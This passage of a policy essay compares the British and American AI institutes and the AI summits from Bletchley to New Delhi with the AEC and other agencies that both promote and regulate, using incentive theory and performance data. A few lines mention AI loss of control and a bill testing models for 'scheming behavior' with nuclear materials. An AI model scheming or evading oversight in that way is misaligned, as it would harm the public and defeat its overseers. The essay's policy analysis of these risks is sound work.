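"Narrowing to security" describes the change of remit better. The institute stopped covering bias, started covering crime, and now works more closely with the defence and police ministries. The description is still incomplete because ministers kept loss of control over AI in the remit, and that could happen without an enemy or a criminal.

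Kyle may also have chosen the name to keep the existing work politically safe. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety less than a month earlier, and Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Meyer saw the new name as part of a strategy of falling into line with Trump. The British government needed American companies' models, so it had good reason to avoid a word that Trump's officials disliked. Kyle's insistence that little would change fits this explanation. But no published document confirms that this was his motive, and nobody can know whether an institute with "safety" in its name would have fared worse.

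The research on loss of control and the growing budget are consistent with the new name having protected the institute's work, but they could also reflect how alarming AI had become by 2026. The name did not guarantee good relations with Washington, if Kyle hoped it would. Nineteen months later, the White House asked companies to hold back their models.

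## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi and after

Britain did not sign the declaration at the AI summit in Paris, and three days later it renamed its institute. Britain had started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with what it called the AI Safety Summit. The next three were the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The series has no charter or permanent staff, so each host has picked its own name and themes.

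### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government called the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories promised to identify shared risks, write policies to deal with them and support safety research. Each could do this in its own way, and the declaration put no limits on any model.

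The more practical results involved fewer governments. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed cooperation on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not join them. According to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, several companies agreed to let the British institute test their models before release, and countries supported a scientific report on AI risk led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

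South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the values that should guide AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The ten countries that had backed testing at Bletchley signed the leaders' declaration, again with the EU. China did not sign but did not rule out taking part in future (*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025)).

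The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a further-reaching ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The statement dealt with thresholds for severe risk. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* called these thresholds red lines and criticized the statement for lacking specifics. The declarations from the next two summits do not mention such thresholds.

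Companies promised more in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each would publish a safety framework setting this out before the summit in France. The companies would choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

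### Paris

President Emmanuel Macron wanted a more optimistic summit in Paris. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a programme built around investment, culture, the environment and access to AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas Bletchley had been limited to 100 people. France announced more than €109 billion of planned investment. The organisers wanted to move public discussion of AI "from science fiction to reality", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

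Fifty-eight countries, this time including China, signed the declaration, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed new work on AI's energy use and its effects on jobs. On safety, they praised the earlier summits and "noted" the promises companies had made in Seoul. They added no commitment on dangerous capabilities, and the only risk they named in the declaration was to the integrity of information.

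US Vice President JD Vance was blunter, telling the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. His warning about regulation is close to that of AEC commissioner Willard Libby, who feared in 1955 that regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

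Vance asked for international rules that would help companies create AI, and he argued that restrictions would protect established firms from new competitors. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the US institute the job of opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason for not signing. According to CSIS, the country reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment.

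Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite, that the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July and promised the AI legislation that has yet to appear. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. But the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. It also quotes a British trade body that welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners.

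### New Delhi

Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris looks weaker after the next summit. In February 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). One section acknowledges "the importance of security in AI systems", but the declaration never mentions national security, so a lack of detail on that subject was as much a reason to refuse in New Delhi as in Paris.

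The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention diversity, gender or the United Nations, so the reported US objections to the Paris text would not have applied. The declaration promises respect for national sovereignty and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Ninety countries, including China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, endorsed it, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Such wide agreement was possible partly because the declaration requires so little. For most of its initiatives, governments only "take note" of what India has set up.

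India was the first host in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It used the summit to attract investment, with a headline total of about $200 billion. The official themes included skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and wider access to computing power. AI companies made new voluntary commitments (Global Government Forum, 2026, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*), but these concerned data on how people use AI rather than what dangerous models might do.

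### Four declarations compared

The table shows how many times four words appear in each main declaration. The count includes plurals and hyphenated forms such as "risk-based", but not related words such as "safe" or "innovative". It covers section headings but not titles or lists of signatories. Lengths are approximate.

| Declaration | Words | Safety | Risk | Innovation | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
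| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Seoul (leaders), 2024 | 680 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Paris, 2025 | 800 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 915 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

"Safety" appears about eleven times per thousand words in the Bletchley text, twelve in the Seoul text, five in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text. The rate of "risk" falls earlier and by more. The rate of "innovation" roughly doubles between Bletchley and Seoul and then hardly changes, so it rises much less than the rate of "safety" falls. "Opportunity", Vance's preferred word, becomes rarer. The later declarations are mostly about spreading AI. The New Delhi text uses "adoption" six times, five of them about adopting AI itself, while the Bletchley text never uses the word.

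Some of these counts are misleading. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), every mention of innovation comes in a set phrase that begins with safety, so the Seoul summit had already made them joint aims. The declaration's low count for "risk" leaves out the thresholds, which were in the ministers' statement and the companies' commitments. Two of the four mentions of safety in the Paris text refer to earlier summits. Even eighteen mentions of "risk" don't show that a government agreed to do anything about it.

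The count is still decent evidence of what governments were willing to say together. The New Delhi declaration uses both "secure" and "trustworthy", which can partly overlap in meaning with "safe". But it does not mention that 28 countries, most of which also endorsed it, had warned of catastrophic harm a little over two years before.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

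METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the rest. Six had published no such policy, including Mistral, the best-known AI developer in France, which had hosted the summit that served as the deadline. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

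The published frameworks are often vague on the most important points. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, although thresholds had been the core of the Seoul promise. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

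The researchers graded documents, so a company that behaved well but had a thin framework would score badly. They also held a young industry to standards that older ones took decades to develop. Their comparison with what competitors had already done is harder to dismiss, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

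The strongest commitment was Anthropic's. Its original policy required it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, five days after the date on the New Delhi declaration, Anthropic (2026) released a new version. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause. One executive explained that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

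The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. The change is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control. The executive's argument also supports the kind of agreement made in Seoul, because a company gives up less by pausing if its competitors must pause too. By 2026 the summits were no longer seeking such agreements.

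Legislators have preserved part of the idea in law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York and the EU have also drawn on company frameworks in their laws, according to GovAI. Some companies had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the summit helped turn the practice of a few developers into one that legislators could require of others.

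### The network and the scientific report

The leaders in Seoul also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. The UK government said the institutes would share what they learned about models and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), described the members as technical bodies that "aim to advance AI safety".

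In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* called this a "re-focus" and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. It also argued that public trust was vital to AI adoption. The new name describes a method but leaves its purpose open, since the same science can measure either how dangerous or how useful a model is.

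So far the network has mostly worked on how to test models well. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026 it completed its first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, so that a weak test does not make a strong model look harmless. The members plan to work on AI agents next. This work is useful to anyone worried about dangerous models, whatever the network is called, but AISI's summary does not mention the incident monitoring that leaders promised in 2024.

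The network also has little power over its members. In one of the accompanying papers, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, except for details that could help people build weapons or get around safeguards. But in June the American member had stopped publishing its assessments of leading American models.

The scientific report that countries had backed at Bletchley kept both its subject and the word "safety". Bengio's team released an interim version for the Seoul summit and the first full International AI Safety Report, with more than a hundred contributors, a week before the Paris summit. In Paris the report was discussed at side events while the leaders talked about investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition, came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit and draws on, among other sources, assessments of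 the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Governments still have a regular account of the evidence, but they no longer have a meeting where anyone expects them to respond to it.

### Access for the many and a forum for the few

The wider agenda has a serious defence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in a speech of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", and said that most developing countries were being left "out in the cold". A government with no frontier developer has almost no influence over how OpenAI trains its models, but it can affect whether its schools have computers or whether AI tools work in its languages. If the summits had discussed only risks created elsewhere, many such governments would have had little reason to attend, and rules written by eleven signatories would have had little authority over other countries.

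People who worked on AI safety had expected some change of priorities in Paris but also expected the hosts to respect what Bletchley had started, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Paris a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign. The best support for their complaint is that governments already discuss development and access at the UN, the G20 and UNESCO, while Bletchley was unusual in bringing the American and Chinese governments and the leading developers together to talk about catastrophic risk.

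Governments can still discuss safety through the network, the report remains, and the Paris signatories also backed a UN scientific panel on AI. But China has never belonged to the network, and a scientific report cannot commit governments to anything. The Bletchley declaration had also called for helping developing countries and closing the digital divide. A later host could have expanded those passages and kept the ones about catastrophe, although the United States might then have again refused to sign. France and India also had reason to prefer a cheerful summit, because both were using theirs to attract investors.

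The next host may restore some of the balance. Switzerland will hold the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Council has also said that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda. Safe use is a narrower aim than the safe development Britain asked for in 2023, since a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The Swiss have left room in the programme for new developments, and the United Arab Emirates will choose the themes for the 2028 summit, which it will host.

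## What research says about agencies with two missions

Politicians who wanted nuclear technology to grow gave the AEC its promotional role, and others with the same aim for AI later moved the US institute and the AI summits toward promotion. These histories don't show how much harm combining two missions in one agency causes, because the same politicians could also have pressured a separate regulator. Economists have a theory of why a dual mandate might bias an agency, and political scientists have some data on whether agencies with several missions do worse.

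### A worker with two tasks

The theory began with employees. In the usual model of incentive pay, a worker has one task, and paying more for results produces more of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on test scores, and critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill pupils in the basic skills tested and neglect to teach clear writing or encourage curiosity.

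An example with invented numbers shows how the same thing could happen in a government agency. Suppose the agency chooses how much effort to put into promotion, *p*, and safety, *s*. Its superiors reward it, in money or praise, with 3 points for each unit of promotion and 1 point for each unit of safety. The burden of this effort is (*p* + *s*)²/2 points, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The agency picks the amounts that maximize reward minus burden, 3*p* + *s* − (*p* + *s*)²/2.

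A little more effort of either kind adds to the cost at a rate of *p* + *s*. The agency adds promotion until that rate reaches 3, the reward for promotion, so its total effort is 3 units. It puts none of that effort into safety, because moving a unit from promotion to safety would earn 2 fewer points for the same effort. The result is *p* = 3 and *s* = 0, even though nobody in the agency is corrupt and its superiors put some value on safety.

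Now suppose a separate agency handles safety, at a cost of *s*²/2. With no other task, it adds safety effort until the extra cost reaches 1, so it chooses *s* = 1. The promotion agency still chooses *p* = 3. Total effort rises from 3 to 4 because there are now two agencies, but enlarging the original one would only have produced more promotion. If the separate agency's superiors stop rewarding safety, it also chooses *s* = 0.

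All these conclusions depend on the assumption that promotion and safety compete for the same capacity, such as engineers' hours or a director's attention. Other assumptions about how the two tasks draw on capacity lead to different conclusions.

| Arrangement | Cost of effort | Promotion | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, shared capacity | (*p* + *s*)²/2 | 3 | 0 |
| One agency, separate capacities | *p*²/2 + *s*²/2 | 3 | 1 |
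| One agency, each task makes the other easier | *p*²/2 + *s*²/2 − *ps*/2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Two agencies | *p*²/2 for one, *s*²/2 for the other | 3 | 1 |
| Two agencies, safety unrewarded | *p*²/2 for one, *s*²/2 for the other | 3 | 0 |

If each task makes the other easier, a combined agency produces more than three times as much safety as a separate one. For example, engineers who help develop reactors might learn where those reactors are likely to fail. The theory therefore supports separation only when each task makes the other harder.

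Real agencies seldom drop safety altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people will do some work without reward because they enjoy it. An employer who can measure only one of two important tasks may then do best to pay a fixed wage, so that the worker is willing to divide their time as asked. The equivalent for a government would be to stop judging an agency by how many reactors it gets built. In the invented example, cutting the reward for promotion from 3 to 1 would make the agency willing to split its effort in any proportion, though it would do less work in total.

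Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to divide many small tasks between two workers. In their model, the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly for results without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. This is a good argument for structural separation, but they acknowledge that some tasks can't be divided this way, such as working fast and working carefully on the same product. Choosing a reactor site is similar, because one decision determines both how close the plant is to its customers and how many people an accident would endanger.

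### Why safety tends to lose

Few officials earn a bonus for results, but many care about their reputations, which affect their next job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) modelled that motive in *The economics of career concerns, part II*. They found that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions it is pursuing. Good results then reveal less about an official's ability, so officials have less reason to work for them. Officials may therefore put less effort into everything, even if they don't favour promotion over safety, which is a different danger from the one in the invented example.

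The law professor Eric Biber applied this kind of economics to American agencies. His paper *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) argues that an agency will tend to underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen simply because Congress can't be sure what the agency is doing and judges it by results it can count, even if the industry hasn't captured the agency and the agency agrees with Congress about what matters. Congress can count finished power plants, for example, but not the accidents that safety reviews prevented.

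An agency could fix this by finding better ways to measure its neglected goal. Biber doubts that many will, because old habits and their staff's professional training favour the main mission. His chief example is the US Forest Service, which some observers have accused of putting timber ahead of its other duties, such as protecting wildlife.

He also thinks that splitting an agency is often impractical because its goals are too closely connected. Congress can instead have a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, or give it the stronger power to block them, as when the Fish and Wildlife Service checks that other agencies' projects will not drive a species to extinction. Blocking powers protect the neglected goal better but lead to more lawsuits and delay. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had a role closer to commenting, since it could state its doubts about the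 Fermi reactor but could not stop the permit.

### Scores for 144 agencies

The best data come from Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a Harvard dissertation that later became a book. Carrigan used ratings that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. For each agency, he averaged the part of the ratings that measured whether programmes had achieved their goals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

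| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another mission | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points below the other two groups combined, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan controlled for funding and each agency's political leaning, which mattered because Bush's office gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

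The mixed agencies did about equally badly at both halves of their work, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on their other programmes. If they had been sacrificing regulation to their other missions, the regulatory programmes should have scored clearly lower. The scores fit the career model, in which officials try less hard at everything, better than the model in which a worker shifts effort to the better-paid task.

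But the ratings are a poor test for the bias that worried the AEC's critics. They measured whether programmes met their stated goals, while the theory predicts that agencies will neglect whatever is hard to measure. An agency could, for example, carry out its target number of inspections but do them badly.

The data also can't establish that combining missions caused the low scores. Congress may give an agency several missions because its work is complicated, and such an agency might struggle however Congress organised it. Carrigan raises this possibility himself. He has a better answer to another objection, that poor performance leads to reorganisation rather than the reverse. Governments tend to break up mixed agencies that fail, which would remove some of the worst from his sample and make the gap look smaller than it is.

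Carrigan tested the most popular explanation, that staff with several missions are unsure of their goals. In government surveys, 29 per cent of employees at the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 per cent elsewhere. This difference accounted for only about a seventh of the gap in scores. His *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes also performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. The AEC had to do this when it paid for the Fermi company's research while deciding whether the company's reactor was safe.

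### A change of wording in aviation

Governments usually separate promotion from regulation after a disaster, to varying degrees. Congress changed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relatively little. The agency had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. That autumn Congress told the FAA to treat safety as its highest priority and removed its duty to promote air commerce.

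It did not create a new agency or take any work away from the old one. Some of the promotional language also remained. Biber quotes the US Code of 2000, which still directed the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". In 2009, he still counted the FAA among the agencies with conflicting goals.

Flying in the United States became much safer over the following decade, but the new wording may have contributed nothing. Flying had already been getting safer for a long time, and in the same years airlines and the FAA began to share far more data about near misses. The new wording also did not keep the FAA at a distance from the companies it regulated. A regulator can depend heavily on a manufacturer without any legal duty to promote it, and the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

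### Japan and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Japan put its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Regulators and promoters had separate offices but answered to the same minister. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, critics blamed this arrangement for lax oversight, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for separating the agency from the ministry. By August the government had decided to move nuclear regulation to the Environment Ministry. The new regulator, an independent commission attached to that ministry, opened in September 2012.

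The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which countries adopted in 1994, requires each member to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan had joined the convention years before the Fukushima accident. The text does not define effective separation or require a different ministry, so a government could satisfy the wording with a separate office in the same ministry. The convention also sets no penalties and relies on members to review one another's reports.

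A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 found collusion between Japan's nuclear regulators and the industry, which is strong evidence that the two had grown too close. The case is weaker evidence that the ministry's structure was the reason, because Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission outside the industry ministry, which advised the government and did not prevent the accident either. Japan has had no comparable accident under its new regulator, but that doesn't settle the question, because it kept most of its reactors shut for years and such accidents are rare under any regulator.

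### Offshore drilling, split and reunited

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected their royalties. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. Within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced he would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue.

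Carrigan found little support for the view, held by many commentators, that an agency collecting money from oil production would be reluctant to restrict drilling. The revenue staff worked far from the offshore staff, with different skills and computer systems, and their usual problem was getting information from them. The government had deliberately kept the two groups apart in 1982 because the agency that previously did both jobs had neglected to collect royalties properly.

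Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, so a conflict between them was possible. This arrangement was also deliberate, because the two agencies that shared the work before 1982 had duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. Carrigan accepts that the combined agency may have favoured production, but he thinks the pressure came mainly from outside, because from the mid-1990s presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. This matches the case in the invented example where superiors stop rewarding safety, and separation would not have helped.

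He bases this on laws, presidential directives, budgets and hearings, which show clearly what politicians wanted but not whether an independent safety agency would have resisted better. Some of the agency's failings had little to do with its missions. Government investigators found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals and hunting trips from oil companies. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked on the same platforms and that some had known the companies' staff all their lives, ties they would also have had in a separate agency.

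Carrigan questions the usual remedy of splitting mixed agencies, arguing that they can do worse than other agencies on average and still be better than what a split would produce. His formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that combining missions can work better than separating them when the underlying jobs need coordination. For example, someone deciding which stretch of seabed to lease needs to know what could go wrong there, even if the government's aims of producing oil and preventing spills conflict. The scores compare existing mixed agencies with other agencies, so they don't show what would happen if a government split a particular one. The NRC's preoccupation with licensing in its early years is one reason for caution about splitting.

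The US government has reversed part of the 2011 split. On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* put leasing and safety back into one agency and left revenue collection separate. The order says management and computer systems were duplicated, and attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to mistakes by companies, not to the old agency's structure. It also says the merger will help the administration pursue "energy dominance". The environmental group NRDC objects to the merger in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. It says the commission that investigated the spill found that combining leasing and safety in one agency created dangerous conflicts of interest.

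Both accounts of the disaster can be true, since companies made the mistakes on the rig and the regulator was supposed to catch them. Carrigan's finding that leasing and safety staff needed to work together supports the merger. But his research also suggests that the order addresses the wrong conflict, because it keeps out the revenue collectors, who seem to have done little harm to safety, and reunites the two groups whose aims were most likely to clash.

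The merger won't provide a clean test of either view. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that both bureaus had already lost scores of employees and that the new agency will oversee a larger leasing programme. If accidents increase, it will be hard to separate the effect of the merger from the effects of fewer staff and more drilling. The order requires the agency's director to report to the interior secretary within a year on the agency's work on safety and inspections, but it does not require anyone to publish the report.

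## What the nuclear and AI cases share and where they differ

Researchers have not settled whether an agency with two missions does worse than two separate agencies would, so the AEC's failings don't prove that the AI institutes will repeat them. The table applies the six signs of promotional drift to the AEC and the AI institutes.

| Sign | AEC, 1954–75 | US institute | UK institute | AI summits |
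|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Promote nuclear power and regulate its safety | Safety science at first; since June 2025, security testing, support for innovation and opposition to burdensome foreign rules | Safety at first; since February 2025, security and crime, with loss of control kept and bias dropped | Safety in 2023; mainly investment, access and adoption by 2026 |
| Legal power | Could grant, refuse and revoke licences | None over developers | None over developers | None |
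| Money and staff | Regulation got 14 per cent of planned spending on civilian reactors in 1974 | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year and more than 100 technical specialists | No permanent staff |
| Reports to | Commissioners who also ran promotion | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Cabinet Office, which also handles AI adoption | Each host government |
| Publication | Published the 1957 accident study, withheld the 1965 update | No assessments of leading American models since June 2026 | Still publishes | Declarations that mention safety less each time; a separate scientific report |
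| Unwelcome findings | Withheld or delayed several, acted on some after outsiders intervened | Kept inside government since June 2026 | Published one that embarrassed a developer and the institute itself | No government has to respond |

The last two rows show the clearest contrast between the institutes. Both lost "safety" from their names in 2025 and neither has legal power, but only the British one still publishes bad news about American models. A name change is therefore a poor guide to how a body will treat bad news.

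The AI institutes most resemble the AEC in their reporting lines. In all three agencies, the people in charge of the safety experts also want the technology to grow.

Money is harder to compare. The AEC paid for both promotion and regulation, so its budget showed which it preferred. Private companies pay for most AI development, so the pressure on the institutes has a different source. The AEC's regulators depended on another division for experiments, whereas an AI institute depends on developers for the models themselves. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how institutes need to work closely with companies to get access, which risks capture and makes them less keen on tougher enforcement. The British institute's report on Anthropic's model is a single counterexample.

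### Power, law and starting point

The AEC could grant or refuse a licence, so bias there was more dangerous than in an institute that can only test and advise. But the AEC's power also produced written decisions that opponents could challenge. The June 2026 order on testing AI models offers no similar basis for a challenge. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so nobody could sue under it if officials ignored their own testing framework.

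The AEC also had a statutory basis, which the AI institutes lack. The statute made it harder to change the agency's name or remit suddenly, but it also made the conflict of interest harder to remove.

Some members of Congress want to give federal AI testing a firmer legal basis. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has a subtitle on the US institute, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. In February, Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026), that would combine evaluation standards with measures to promote innovation. If Congress turned the institute's present task list into law, it would be making much the same trade as it did in 1954, because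 the institute would become harder to close but its duty to oppose foreign regulation would also become harder to remove.

Other proposals would move some of the testing to the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's laboratories and development work. The ATOMIC Act, sponsored by Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have the department's laboratories test large developers' models for nuclear dangers before release. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold President Biden used. The nuclear dangers include helping someone build a bomb and "scheming behavior" involving weapons or nuclear materials. A Senate bill would put a broader AI risk programme in the same department, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

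The department is a sensible place to test AI models for nuclear dangers, because few people outside it are allowed to know which answers would be dangerous. It is a less obvious place for AI safety work in general, because Congress separated reactor licensing from reactor development in 1974.

The AEC was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety from the day it began licensing private reactors, so nobody can compare its safety work before and after it took on promotion. The AI safety institutes began as testers inside departments that promote industry, so outsiders can measure later changes against that early work.

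### Promotion, narrowing and political control

A government body may start promoting the technology, narrow its work to security, or lose control of its staff and findings to politicians. Calling all three changes "drift" can obscure their different causes and remedies.

The US institute has gained a promotional aim, narrowed its work and lost some independence. Its 2025 mandate added support for innovation and dropped work on privacy and discrimination, and in 2026 the White House pushed out a director and stopped some of its reports. The UK institute has mainly narrowed its work. The NRC has gained a promotional aim and lost some independence from the president, but it has not narrowed its work since 2025.

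*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies two shifts in the UK institute's mandate in fifteen months, first from broad safety to national security and then to a formal security remit. It objects that the new name put civil society's concerns out of scope. That objection is about the mandate becoming narrower, not about the institute promoting AI.

The halt to publication in the United States is harder to classify, because security concerns, political control and a wish to spare American companies would all have the same result.

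The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Moving an institute out of a department that promotes industry would address the conflict with promotion, and broadening its mandate would address the narrowing of its scope, but neither would do much to stop a president from dismissing officials he dislikes.

That last problem has worsened since 1974. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. If Congress copied the NRC for AI today, the new commissioners would probably have less protection than the NRC's first ones did.

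The federation proposes relying less on agencies. A clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that opt in, would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators under Trump's September accord, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Having the clearinghouse assign auditors would remove some of that incentive, but the most careless companies could decline to opt in.

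### Twenty years and fifteen months

The intervals below run from each founding date to the change that followed it.

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 30 August 1954 | NRC's first day, 19 January 1975 | 20 years, 4 months and 20 days |
| Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | Revoked, 20 January 2025 | 14 months and 21 days |
| Bletchley declaration, 1 November 2023 | Paris declaration, 11 February 2025 | 15 months and 10 days |
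| UK AI Safety Institute, 2 November 2023 | Renamed, 14 February 2025 | 15 months and 12 days |
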